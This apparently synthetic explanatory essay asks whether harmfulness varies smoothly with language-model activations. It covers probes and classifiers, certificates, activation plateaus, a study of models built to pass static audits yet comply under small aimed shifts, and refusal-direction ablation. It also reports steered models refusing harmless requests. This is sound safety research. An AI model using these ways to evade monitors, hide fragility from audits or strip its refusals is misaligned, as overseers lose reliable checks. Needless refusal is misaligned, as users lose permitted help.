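# Is harmfulness a smooth function of what a model represents?

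## What would it mean for harmfulness to be smooth?

Companies that offer large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, train them to decline dangerous requests. Many also run monitors, meaning any systems that flag harmful use while a model runs. A monitor generalises from examples of harmful and harmless cases, so its developers count on new cases resembling the old ones. This works only if cases that give the monitor similar inputs are also about equally dangerous. Harmfulness would have to be a smooth function of the monitor's input, so that a small change in the input never turns a harmless case into a very harmful one.

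### Models and monitors

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer uses the running vector at each token position to compute an update, then adds the update to that vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector the model computes at a given layer and position. The model uses the final activation at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

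In a 2026 Dartmouth thesis, Xu defines a refusal as a reply that declines to give unsafe help. Harmful compliance is a reply that gives such help, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets harmful compliance from a model trained to refuse.

One kind of monitor, the safety classifier, is a separate model that reads the prompt or the reply and judges whether it is harmful. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) lists Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma as examples. Another kind, the probe, is much smaller and uses activations that the main model has already computed. A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Since a conversation has many token positions, the probe's designers also have to decide how to combine many activations into one. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports that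 its probes trained on the plain average over all tokens do worse on long inputs, where the rest of the text dilutes a short dangerous passage, and that a moving average fixes this.

### Four functions

"Harmfulness is a smooth function of what the model represents" sounds like a single claim. It runs together four functions, any of which could be smooth while the others are not:

- from the prompt to the activation
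- from the activation to the reply
- from the reply to realised harm, meaning harm that actually results
- from the activation to the monitor's score

A prompt leads to harm through the activation and then the reply. The monitor's score branches off this path and does not itself cause harm.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, where "almost surely" means with probability one over the model's random initial weights. Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same activation. So two requests that differ in harmfulness almost surely have different activations, and insofar as the wording determines how harmful a request is, harmfulness is a function of the activation. But that function need not be smooth. It could be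 as arbitrary as a lookup table, since the theorem allows a harmless request and a very harmful one to have nearly identical activations.

A change in a model's activations could affect its reply more in some parts of activation space than in others. The reply might stay the same throughout one region, called a stable region, and change abruptly at its edge.

The harm a reply causes depends on the reader and the circumstances as well as the reply, so it is not a function of the reply alone. For example, an explanation of how a poison acts can help a nurse, but someone else could use it to hurt people. One can average the harm over likely readers, but any smoothness is then a property of that average.

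The monitor's score can change when nothing on the main path does. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier that is itself a language model. The experimenters measured the average shift in its activations when a request is worded more explicitly, then added that shift to its activations on less explicit requests, without changing the text. This flipped the verdict to unsafe. A shift learned from harmless text had nearly the same effect. This is one intervention on one classifier, but it shows that the score can change without any change in danger.

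### Lipschitz constants and margins

A function is continuous if its output changes as little as one likes, provided the input changes little enough. Continuity puts no figure on "enough". The Lipschitz condition does. A function f satisfies it with constant L if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which f can magnify a change in its input.

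This leads straight to a guarantee about decisions. Call the distance between a score and the threshold the margin. If the score can change by at most L for each unit that the input moves, then the input has to move at least margin divided by L before the score can reach the threshold, and inside that radius the decision cannot change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with guarantees of this kind, call such a radius a certificate. (For a classifier that picks the highest of several scores, the top two can move towards each other at once. With ordinary Euclidean distance the guaranteed radius is then smaller by a factor of √2.)

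A linear probe gives an activation x the score w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Its Lipschitz constant is the length of w. Suppose that length is 0.5 and an activation scores 2 above the threshold. Shifting the activation by δ changes the score by w·δ, which is at most 0.5 times the length of δ. The activation must therefore move by at least 2 / 0.5 = 4 to reach the threshold. For a linear probe this bound is exact, because a shift of length 4 directly against w lands on the threshold.

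The margin and the constant mean little separately. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by ten raises the margin to 20 and the constant to 5 but leaves the radius at 4. The radius also means little until someone measures how far apart the activations of ordinary prompts are. If the activations of two paraphrases of one request are typically 10 apart, a radius of 4 around one does not reach the other.

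More importantly, the calculation bounds the probe's score but doesn't measure danger. If the probe puts a dangerous request 2 points on the safe side, the same calculation guarantees that it will also pass everything within a distance of 4. Brau and colleagues point out that certificates in general establish only that a prediction is stable, so a model that is confidently wrong at one point stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

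A small Lipschitz constant is also easy to obtain, and can be a defect. If a probe averages over all tokens of a 1,000-token input, moving the activation at one position moves the average by only a thousandth as much. A single activation would therefore have to move 4,000 to lower the probe's score by 2 points. This averaging makes the probe very stable, but it also dilutes the signal from a short dangerous passage.

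Extending the guarantee from the probe to the whole model is much harder. The constants of successive layers multiply, so thirty layers that each magnify by at most 1.5 give a combined bound of about 190,000, usually far above the true value. Attention, which lets each token position draw on the others, has no global Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) collects bounds that hold inside a limited region and grow with the length of the sequence and the size of the input. Attempts to certify safety classifiers, such as *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), work with regions of activation space instead of raw text.

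### Why a label has to jump

If harmfulness is a label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, then it must jump somewhere along any straight line through activation space from a harmless case to a harmful one, because it has no values in between. As Brau and colleagues note, this means that no classifier that ever changes its answer can satisfy the Lipschitz condition. When people call a classifier Lipschitz, they mean that the score used to compute the label is Lipschitz.

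It is therefore more useful to ask where the label's boundary lies, how many real cases fall near it, and whether the distance measure reflects the differences that matter than to ask whether the label is smooth. A sharp boundary causes few problems if few real cases fall near it, but when students, pharmacists and poisoners all ask about the same compounds, any boundary will misclassify some of them.

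A graded quantity, such as the expected number of injuries, could vary smoothly where a safe/unsafe label cannot, but the label can't replace that quantity. *ObserverBench* (2026) studies systems that can block or review only a limited number of requests and so have to rank them by how much harm each could cause. Even a classifier that separates safe from unsafe requests without error can select less harmful requests over more harmful ones, because its label doesn't indicate severity.

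Choosing the distance is the hardest of these matters, and the problem predates language models. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) wanted lenders and advertisers to treat similar people similarly. They formalized this as a Lipschitz condition, under which the probability of each outcome may differ between two people by no more than the distance between them. This approach depends on a distance that captures how similar two people are for the task at hand, and Dwork and colleagues consider obtaining one among the most challenging parts of their scheme. They also point out that the condition can always be satisfied by treating everyone the same.

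Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance aligned with the true labels if every case lies closer to all cases that share its label than to any case that does not. With an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, we could classify every new case correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. Building an aligned distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. For harm, this means we can't simply assume a distance in which "near" means "equally dangerous", because anyone who had one could already classify harmfulness perfectly.

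They also showed that a guarantee based on the wrong distance can cause errors. They took a model for recognising handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87%, meaning that for 87% of the test images, no alteration of up to 0.4 in each pixel could change its correct answer. Then they altered images within that limit so that people saw a different digit. The model's agreement with human labellers fell to 60% for images altered by an algorithm and to 12% for images altered by hand. The guarantee still held, so the model kept its original answer even though the correct answer had changed. Digits are a toy problem, but the same failure can occur whenever the distance overlooks something the true label depends on. That seems at least as likely for harm as for handwriting.

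### Text has no small steps

A prompt is a string of discrete symbols, so it can't be changed gradually the way an image can be made 1% darker. This means there is no obvious way to define a small neighborhood around a prompt.

Luo and colleagues suggest the Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. They describe a text classifier designed to have a bounded Lipschitz constant in that distance. The distance is mathematically valid but a poor guide to meaning. Inserting two letters turns "legal" into "illegal", while translating a text into French changes nearly every character but not how harmful the text is.

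The smoothness condition is also uninformative for text. Two different prompts are always at least one edit apart, so a label of 0 or 1 never changes by more than 1 per edit. Every labelling of prompts, however arbitrary, therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The argument that a label must jump doesn't apply either, because it requires a continuous path between prompts, and text has none. The remaining question is how often the labels disagree among prompts that are close in some sensible respect.

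Distances become continuous again in activation space, but a user's prompts can't reach most of that space. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and each prompt produces a single point at a given layer and position, so these prompts reach only finitely many points. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) uses the term "holes" for the activations in between, which no prompt produces. The paper studies steering, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. It proves that steering almost surely pushes the activations into a hole. It also reports a search on three openly available models for prompts that would reproduce steered activations, which found no match.

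This is partly good news for the probe with a radius of 4. Its guarantee covers every point in the ball, including those no prompt can reach, so the nearest prompt that flips the decision may be much further away. But the theorem concerns only exact matches, and a prompt could produce an activation very near a steered one and get the same reply. The failed searches are evidence against near matches, but they could cover only a small fraction of possible prompts. How reassuring the unreachable points are depends on how smoothly the reply varies with the activation, which the theorem doesn't establish.

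### Average case and worst case

How smooth a function looks depends on whether it is tested with random perturbations, which are small changes drawn at random, or worst-case perturbations, which are the most damaging changes of the same size. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard for each. Average-case robustness is measured by the expected error over random changes, and worst-case robustness by the largest error that any allowed change can cause. The paper proposes a standard in between, which requires a classifier to be right for all but a small fraction ρ of the allowed changes. If ρ = 0.01, for example, the classifier must be right for 99% of them.

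Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, for a linear classifier in d dimensions, flipping the decision takes a random shift roughly √d times as long as the worst-case one. This is because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the weights w, with only about 1/√d of its length pointing along them. If the example's activations have 4,096 numbers, √d is 64, so a probe whose decision can be flipped by a well-chosen shift of 4 would need a random shift of about 256. The same holds approximately for gently curved boundaries.

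An attacker does not need full control either. Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose any shift within a random m-dimensional subspace, for whom the factor is √(d/m). If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the factor drops from 64 to 10, and a shift of about 40 is enough.

A test with random noise therefore tells us very little about jailbreaks, which people find by searching. Brau and colleagues observe that worst-case perturbations are easy to compute but rarely occur by chance. In ordinary use, rewording a request presumably moves its activation along directions that carry meaning and style, and the probe's weights may well point along some of those. Neither random noise nor worst-case search represents this kind of change well, so regularity over real traffic has to be measured on real traffic.

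### Reading a monitor's scores

Most of the evidence on monitors is reported in a few standard metrics. One is AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a monitor gives four harmful requests the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The harmful request scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless request, so the AUROC is 17/20, or 0.85.

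An operator has to set a threshold to act on the scores. At 0.5, the monitor catches three of the four harmful requests and flags one of the five harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. At 0.75, it catches only two of the harmful requests and flags none of the harmless ones. The AUROC does not change with the threshold because it depends only on how the scores rank the requests.

Even a low false-positive rate can overwhelm an operator with false alarms, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a monitor catches 75 of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It will also flag about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one in a hundred of its flags will be correct.

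A probe can have a perfect AUROC within every subgroup of requests and still fail when one threshold is applied to all of them. In *ObserverBench*, a probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 within every subgroup, defined by the kind of operation and the format, but the scale of its scores shifted between subgroups. Suppose harmless requests score 1 and 2 and harmful ones 3 and 4 in one group, while harmless requests score 5 and 6 and harmful ones 7 and 8 in another. The ranking within each group is perfect, but a threshold of 4.5 flags everything in the second group and nothing in the first, and the AUROC over both groups together is 0.75.

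A probe can also score high because the test is easy. The LessWrong post *harmfulness directions in olmo 1* tracked probes through the training of OLMo, an openly documented language model, and found very high AUROC almost from the start, before the model could have learned much. The post suggests that a few words were probably enough to separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, which came from a general collection of instructions. A harder test uses matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests that share a topic and similar wording. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) uses this kind of contrast to examine whether a probe's score, and the threshold its designers fixed on other data, still work when vocabulary alone doesn't distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones.

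## Do small changes in activations produce small changes in output?

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of thirty layers gives a bound too loose to show whether nearby activations lead to similar replies. Researchers therefore measure this directly by moving an activation partway through a model, running the remaining layers, and recording how much the output changes. As they move the activation further, the output of most of the models they have tried hardly changes at first and then changes abruptly.

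### Blending two prompts

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, blended the activations of two prompts. They ran each prompt through a model and recorded its activation at the last token after the first layer. Call these A and B. They then ran the first prompt again, but replaced A with the blend

A + α(B − A)

and let the remaining layers run as usual. At α = 0 the run is unaltered, and at α = 1 B has fully replaced A. For 50 evenly spaced values of α, they measured how far the activation after the last layer lay from its value in the unaltered run. They divided each distance by the distance at α = 1, so that every curve goes from 0 to 1. If the output moved in proportion to the activation, the curve would be a straight line.

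Janiak and colleagues started with a few handmade pairs of prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model. Both prompts in one pair began "The house at the end of the street was", but one ended in "very" and the other in "in", so the likely next words differed. The curve was flat near both ends and jumped sharply in between. In another pair, a cloud of "mist" or "dust" rose from an old book, and the curve was nearly straight. They concluded that the dissimilar prompts lie in two different stable regions with a boundary between them, while the similar prompts probably share one region.

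Dividing each curve by its own endpoint hides how much the output changed in total, so a straight curve shows that the output changed steadily, but the total change could still be large.

To see whether the jumps were typical, the team ran 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books through five Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each pair, they recorded the steepest slope of the curve. A straight line has a slope of 1 throughout, and a slope of 10 means the output is changing ten times as fast as its average over the path. The jumps were sharper in larger models. Models with random weights gave nearly straight curves, and the jumps developed and sharpened during training. Maps of two-dimensional slices through activation space showed patches of nearly constant output. The borders of these patches became sharper during training, and a few patches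 seemed to split.

With unrelated passages, though, the endpoint of the curve differs from what the model would compute for the second passage, because only the last position changes and B passes through the remaining layers alongside the first passage's other tokens. This complicates the claim that the regions follow meaning. In Qwen2-0.5B, the pairs with the gentlest curves consistently shared their last token, often just "the" or a comma, but little else. After a single layer, the activation at the last position presumably still reflects mostly the token itself, so the gentle curves may show only that the same word gives similar activations, which is a much weaker finding. In Qwen2-1.5B, Janiak and colleagues also blended activations after the seventh layer, where the last position can draw on more of the context, and the jump was smoother but still clear.

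They also noticed that the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs shrank in the larger Qwen2 models. They guess that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts. If so, larger models may distinguish between prompts that smaller ones treat alike. This could help a model treat a harmful request differently from a similarly worded legitimate one, but it would also make the output less regular across such pairs.

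### Plateaus in other models

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) had found these flat stretches in GPT-2 small a few months earlier, and named them activation plateaus in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They rotated an activation towards a random direction while keeping its length fixed, and the model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change at once. So the output is insensitive to small changes around the activations that real text produces, but not everywhere in the model's activation space.

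*Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) repeated the blending experiment in GPT-2 Large and again found plateaus for some pairs of prompts and fairly straight curves for others. The main exception has been Gemma, Google's family of open models. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and gave no details. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) did find plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, along with five other models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, but it rotated activations instead of blending them, which may account for the difference. All these models are small compared with the strongest current ones, and the evidence for a trend towards sharper jumps comes from only five models.

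Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that the plateaus form gradually, as each layer makes the flat parts a little flatter and the jump steeper. Besides attention, every layer contains a block called an MLP, which processes each token position separately. When the researchers held the output of the MLP blocks constant across the blend, the plateaus vanished, but holding attention constant made little difference.

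Layers that each make a mild change can together produce a sharp jump. As a toy example, suppose each layer takes a point a fraction t of the way from A to B and moves it to 3t² − 2t³. Over five layers, a point that starts at 40% moves to 35%, 28%, 20%, 10% and then 3%, while a point that starts at 60% ends up at 97%. At the midpoint, each layer magnifies small differences by 1.5, so ten layers magnify them by 58. Close to A and B, differences shrink almost to nothing. A model can therefore have a huge Lipschitz constant and still be very stable around most of the activations it computes.

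The reason training produces plateaus is less clear. Heimersheim and Mendel were testing a theory about superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions. These features would overlap and interfere with each other, so the model would need a way to correct small errors. A commenter on their report objected that correct behaviour and features that correspond to directions would produce plateaus even without superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim allow that plateaus may reflect some other kind of learned robustness, such as a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards the ones that real text produces.

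Two other experiments bear on whether small errors disappear. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that after a vector is added to the residual stream, the stream drifts back towards its normal direction over the following layers. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that small shifts grow quickly in the first few layers, hold steady through the middle and shrink again near the end. It also reports that their effect is almost exactly proportional to their initial size (the fitted exponent is 0.993, where 1 is exactly proportional). This is evidence against a threshold below which errors vanish, but it is compatible with a plateau that slopes very gently, so "stable" is best read as "changing slowly".

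### Some directions matter more

How far a plateau extends depends heavily on the direction. *Finding features in Transformers* (2026) compared random directions with contrastive ones, which are average differences in activations between paired prompts that differ in a single concept, such as English versus Mandarin. In Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, shifts along contrastive directions changed the later activations at much smaller angles than random shifts did. According to a reply under the post, the text generated by the Qwen model began to change at about the same angle as the activations, and a rotation of about 20° toward Mandarin turned about 80% of the output tokens into Mandarin. At least in this model, the end of a plateau in the activations therefore seems to coincide with a change that a reader would notice.

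Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then tested mixtures of two contrastive directions. If only the size of a shift mattered after rescaling each direction by its sensitivity, an even mixture would leave the plateau at the same distance as either direction alone. They fitted an exponent p to the shape of the plateau's edge. Under this fit, an even mixture has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either direction alone, a factor that equals 1 when p = 2. They found p of about 2 for random directions and about 2.3 for contrastive ones. The factor for contrastive directions is therefore only about 1.05, so the language model is consistently but only slightly more sensitive to pure concepts than to mixtures. Sensitivity differs far more between individual directions. Measured by the change in next-token probabilities, the most sensitive directions they tried were up to 70 times as sensitive as the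 least.

### Stable output and harm

None of these experiments measured harm. They compared internal vectors or next-token probabilities, mostly on passages from books and web pages, and few looked at a complete reply. A reply can change much more than those measurements suggest. Suppose a model always picks the most likely next token, and a shift lowers the probability of a token that begins a refusal from 51% to 49%, just below the probability of a token that begins an answer. The model now starts to comply, and every later token depends on that start.

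Stability can also be harmless or dangerous, depending on the output. If a model gives a detailed answer about a poison everywhere in a stable region, it will still help a poisoner after any small change that stays within that region. The relevant measure for safety is how far, and in which direction, an activation has to move before the model switches from refusing to complying.

### Random and aimed shifts

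A plateau measured with random shifts is a poor guide to that distance. An activation in OLMo-7B has 4,096 numbers, so a random shift typically changes a linear score w·x by only 1/64 as much as a shift of the same length along w. The squared components of a random shift of length 1 add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so the squared component along w averages 1/4,096, whose square root is 1/64.

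Trying many random shifts does not help much, because the component along w closely follows a bell curve. Only about one random shift in 30,000 raises the score by at least a sixteenth as much as the best-aimed one. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) works through a linear example with 2,500 dimensions, in which the classifier tolerates random noise at least 15 times as large as the worst-case shift. The factor of 15 is below √2,500 = 50 because the calculation allows random noise to cause an error in only 1% of cases, which is a stricter test than whether a typical draw causes an error.

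Language models are not linear, and the extension to curved boundaries by Fawzi and colleagues allows only very slight curvature. With 4,096 dimensions and a single random direction, their proof requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be more than 20,000 times the distance from the activation to the boundary. This condition may be stricter than necessary, since their formula fitted real image classifiers well. But there is no particular reason to expect the boundary between refusal and compliance to be that flat, so we need to measure the gap between random and aimed shifts in a language model.

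### The audit gap

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*. They distinguish static audits, which only observe a model, from audits that intervene on it, for example by shifting its activations. The audit gap is the difference between the safety that static audits can certify and the vulnerability that an intervention reveals. To show that this gap is possible, they built altered versions of three small open models, designed to pass static audits but fail under small internal shifts. They call the altered versions dissociated models and the originals their bases.

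The static audits found no consistent difference between the dissociated models and their bases. On 60 direct requests for harmful help, the dissociated models complied with 0 to 5% and their bases with 0 to 13%. A probe trained on each base to tell refusals from harmful compliance had an AUROC of almost exactly 1 on both versions. The probe correctly identified the refusals, but its scores on them contain no information about how close the model had been to complying.

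The experimenters then shifted the activations at a middle layer. For each prompt, an optimiser searched for a shift, at most 6% of the activation's length, that would make the model comply. As a control, they added random shifts of the same size. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests with which each model complied. The last column gives the average number of steps of fine-tuning (further training) on harmful examples before compliance reached 80%.

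| Model | Aimed shift | Random shift | Steps to 80% compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 3% | 1% | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B, dissociated | 54% | 0% | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 9% | 5% | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, dissociated | 86% | 1% | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, base | 48% | 12% | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, dissociated | 82% | 7% | 5 |

Random shifts had almost no effect. The highest compliance rate, 12% for the Qwen base, is close to the 13% that model showed without any shift on a different set of requests. The aimed shifts were small: a shift of 6% can rotate an activation by at most about 3.4°, whereas GPT-2 small's output changed little under random rotations of about 40°. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models, layers and measures of change, but it illustrates how a model's output can be stable under large random shifts and still change sharply under a small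 aimed one.

The linear arithmetic doesn't carry over exactly, however. Activations in the Qwen model have 2,048 numbers, so by that arithmetic a random shift should need to be about 45 times as long as the best-aimed one. In a separate steering test, a 6% push along a direction chosen to elicit harm brought the dissociated Qwen model to 96% compliance at its most sensitive layer. A 24% push in a random direction, only four times as long, brought it to 92%. The test used one random direction and 24 prompts, and a push well below 6% along the chosen direction might also have worked. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on the factor of √d for protection from random disturbances. A random 24% push had no effect on the dissociated Gemma and Llama models.

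To express how easily a model gives way as a single number, Jiang and colleagues propose the Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS). For one prompt and one shift δ, it is

LVS = max(0, S − S′) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

where S is the harmlessness of the normal reply, as rated by a separate model, and S′ is the harmlessness of the reply after the shift. If a shift of length 9 lowers the rating by 1.5, the score is about 1.5 / 2.3 = 0.65. The score for a whole model is the median over prompts. At the targeted layer, the dissociated models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as their bases, although for Qwen the difference was within the range of chance.

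Like a Lipschitz constant, the LVS divides a change in output by the size of the shift that caused it. A Lipschitz constant provides a guarantee because it is a maximum over all inputs, but the LVS is a median, which can stay low even if nearly half the prompts are very fragile. The LVS also depends on the scale of a model's activations, so it is unsuitable for comparing different families of models. A model that already complies with everything scores near zero because a shift can't make it comply more, so Jiang and colleagues interpret the LVS together with the compliance rates.

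Fine-tuning changes the weights instead of the activations, but it gave the same ordering. The dissociated models passed 80% compliance by the fifth step, the first one checked. They also complied sooner than their bases on harmful examples from a source not used to build them, although the dissociated Gemma model needed about 13 steps, compared with 20 for its base.

Ordinary testing might have been able to tell the versions apart. On 15 simple jailbreaks, the dissociated Llama model complied with five and its base with none. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to chance because the difference was not statistically significant and went the other way for Gemma. But when they ran an automated search for jailbreaks on the Llama pair, it succeeded on 52% of 25 requests for the dissociated model and 16% for the base. So, at least for Llama, text could trigger the weakness, and a larger set of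 jailbreaks might have exposed it without access to the activations.

The activations also contained a clue that neither static audit used. At the last token of a harmful request, the dissociated models' middle-layer activations were close to those of an openly harmful version of the same model, measured along the line from the base to that version, even when they went on to refuse. The probe missed this because it was applied only to the tokens of the reply. An auditor would need the openly harmful version to check for this.

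### Ordinary models

The dissociated models show that a model can pass these static audits and still be one small shift away from compliance, so passing does not by itself prove that a model is robust. They are not evidence of how common such models are, because Jiang and colleagues built them to have this property and do not claim that ordinary training produces it.

The bases are more informative on that question because they are ordinary released models. Gemma and Llama mostly withstood the aimed shifts, but Qwen 2.5 3B's compliance rose from 12% under random shifts to 48% under aimed ones, even though nobody had built a weakness into it. Qwen had also refused less reliably before any shift was applied, so a static audit would have given some warning.

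Jiang and colleagues ran a similar audit on four larger safety-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 60 harmful requests. Under the aimed shifts, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B each complied with 2% of the requests, and a version of the Llama model with extra protection against such attacks complied with none. These low rates are reassuring, but zero out of 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and the optimiser may have missed a damaging shift.

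Qwen2.5-7B was again the most easily affected model. Aimed shifts raised its compliance to 23%, compared with 15% for random shifts, a difference that could be due to chance. Shifting its activations along its refusal direction, which makes a model more or less likely to refuse, had a clearer effect. With a 6% shift, it complied with 16 of the 60 requests, twice as many as with a random shift of the same length.

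## How does refusal respond to a push in one direction?

Refusal directions like the one along which Jiang and colleagues shifted Qwen2.5-7B usually come from a simple calculation. Researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and token position each time, and average each set. The difference-in-means vector is

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

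Its direction is the one in which the two groups differ on average, and its length is the distance between the two averages.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed this vector for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 128 requests of each kind. They then tried two interventions. When they added r to the activations at one layer, the models began to refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The second intervention removes whatever component an activation has along the direction. If r̂ is r rescaled to length 1, the new activation is

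x′ = x − (r̂·x) r̂

With this component gone, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests.

Adding the vector tests whether the direction is enough to cause refusal, and removing it tests whether refusal depends on the direction. In each model, one direction passed both tests. Arditi and colleagues called this an existence proof, which doesn't establish whether other directions would also pass. They cautioned that the direction might stand for something like "harm" or "danger", and later work on a separate harmfulness direction took up that possibility.

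### Several directions work

Many others do. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, replaced the averages with an optimiser. It searched for directions that cause refusal when added and end it when removed, while leaving replies to harmless requests alone. They found whole cones of such directions. A cone here consists of every sum

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

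in which b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular directions and no coefficient λ is negative. Models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families all had cones of up to five dimensions. To check them, the researchers drew 256 directions from each cone and tested every one. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the drawn directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models, so the claim that every direction in a cone controls refusal is weakest for the largest cones.

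Perpendicular directions can still interfere with each other. Removing one sometimes weakened another in later layers, because the layers in between mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that don't affect each other in any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them at once eliminated more refusals. They conclude that several mechanisms drive refusal, but note that they optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct ones.

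Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a missing attachment or a question about the model's childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-in-means vector for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two of these vectors was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of 53° to 66°), and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling error can't explain these differences, since vectors from different samples of the same kind had cosines above 0.95. Yet a strong push along any of the 11 vectors made Gemma refuse nearly every request, harmful or not.

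The choice of direction mostly affected the wording of the refusal. When Joad and colleagues pushed Gemma along the direction for questions that treat it as a person, it turned down harmful requests by citing its own limitations in all 25 cases they examined. Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B gave safety explanations most often in the same experiment, so the link between direction and wording is weaker in those models. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reports a similar effect, also in Gemma-2-9B, after splitting the refusal direction into two groups of features. One group made the model warn that learning Spanish is "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor", and the other made it answer that a language model can't personally learn anything. Each group caused refusals on only about 15% of 50 harmless questions, but random features caused none.

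A vector with thousands of non-zero entries is still one direction. *Refusal Steering* (2025) found that its steering vector for an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has sizeable entries in many coordinates, and takes this as a sign that refusal does not lie along a single direction. The entries show only that the vector doesn't line up with a few individual coordinates.

### Safety refusal and refusal on instruction

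*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) reports that one direction is enough to reliably control refusals that come from safety training in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. A single direction caused or ended refusal about as well as two, three or five did. Different extraction methods gave different directions, but these worked about equally well.

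Removing that dimension did little when the prompt told the model to refuse every request. Wang and colleagues then extracted directions from these refusals by comparing replies that declined a harmless question with replies that answered it. Removing five of them still didn't end the refusals in Llama. In Qwen, it affected the refusals but also made the text incoherent.

These findings are compatible. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two numbers in its activation, a + b, is above 4. Harmful requests give a = 3 and b = 3, and harmless ones give 0 and 0. For a harmful request, setting either number to zero leaves a sum of 3, so the model no longer refuses. Adding 5 to either number makes it refuse harmless requests. Two perpendicular directions therefore pass both 2024 tests, and so does every direction between them. These directions form a two-dimensional cone, although the model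 makes only one comparison. Refusal here is steerable in one dimension in the sense that any one of these directions is enough.

We can add a third number, c, which is 5 if the prompt tells the model to refuse everything and 0 otherwise. The model now refuses when a + b + c is above 4. Removing a and b no longer ends every refusal, because c alone can exceed the threshold. Pushing along c still causes refusals, presumably in different words. This matches the findings that 11 directions have similar effects and that the safety direction doesn't cover refusal in general.

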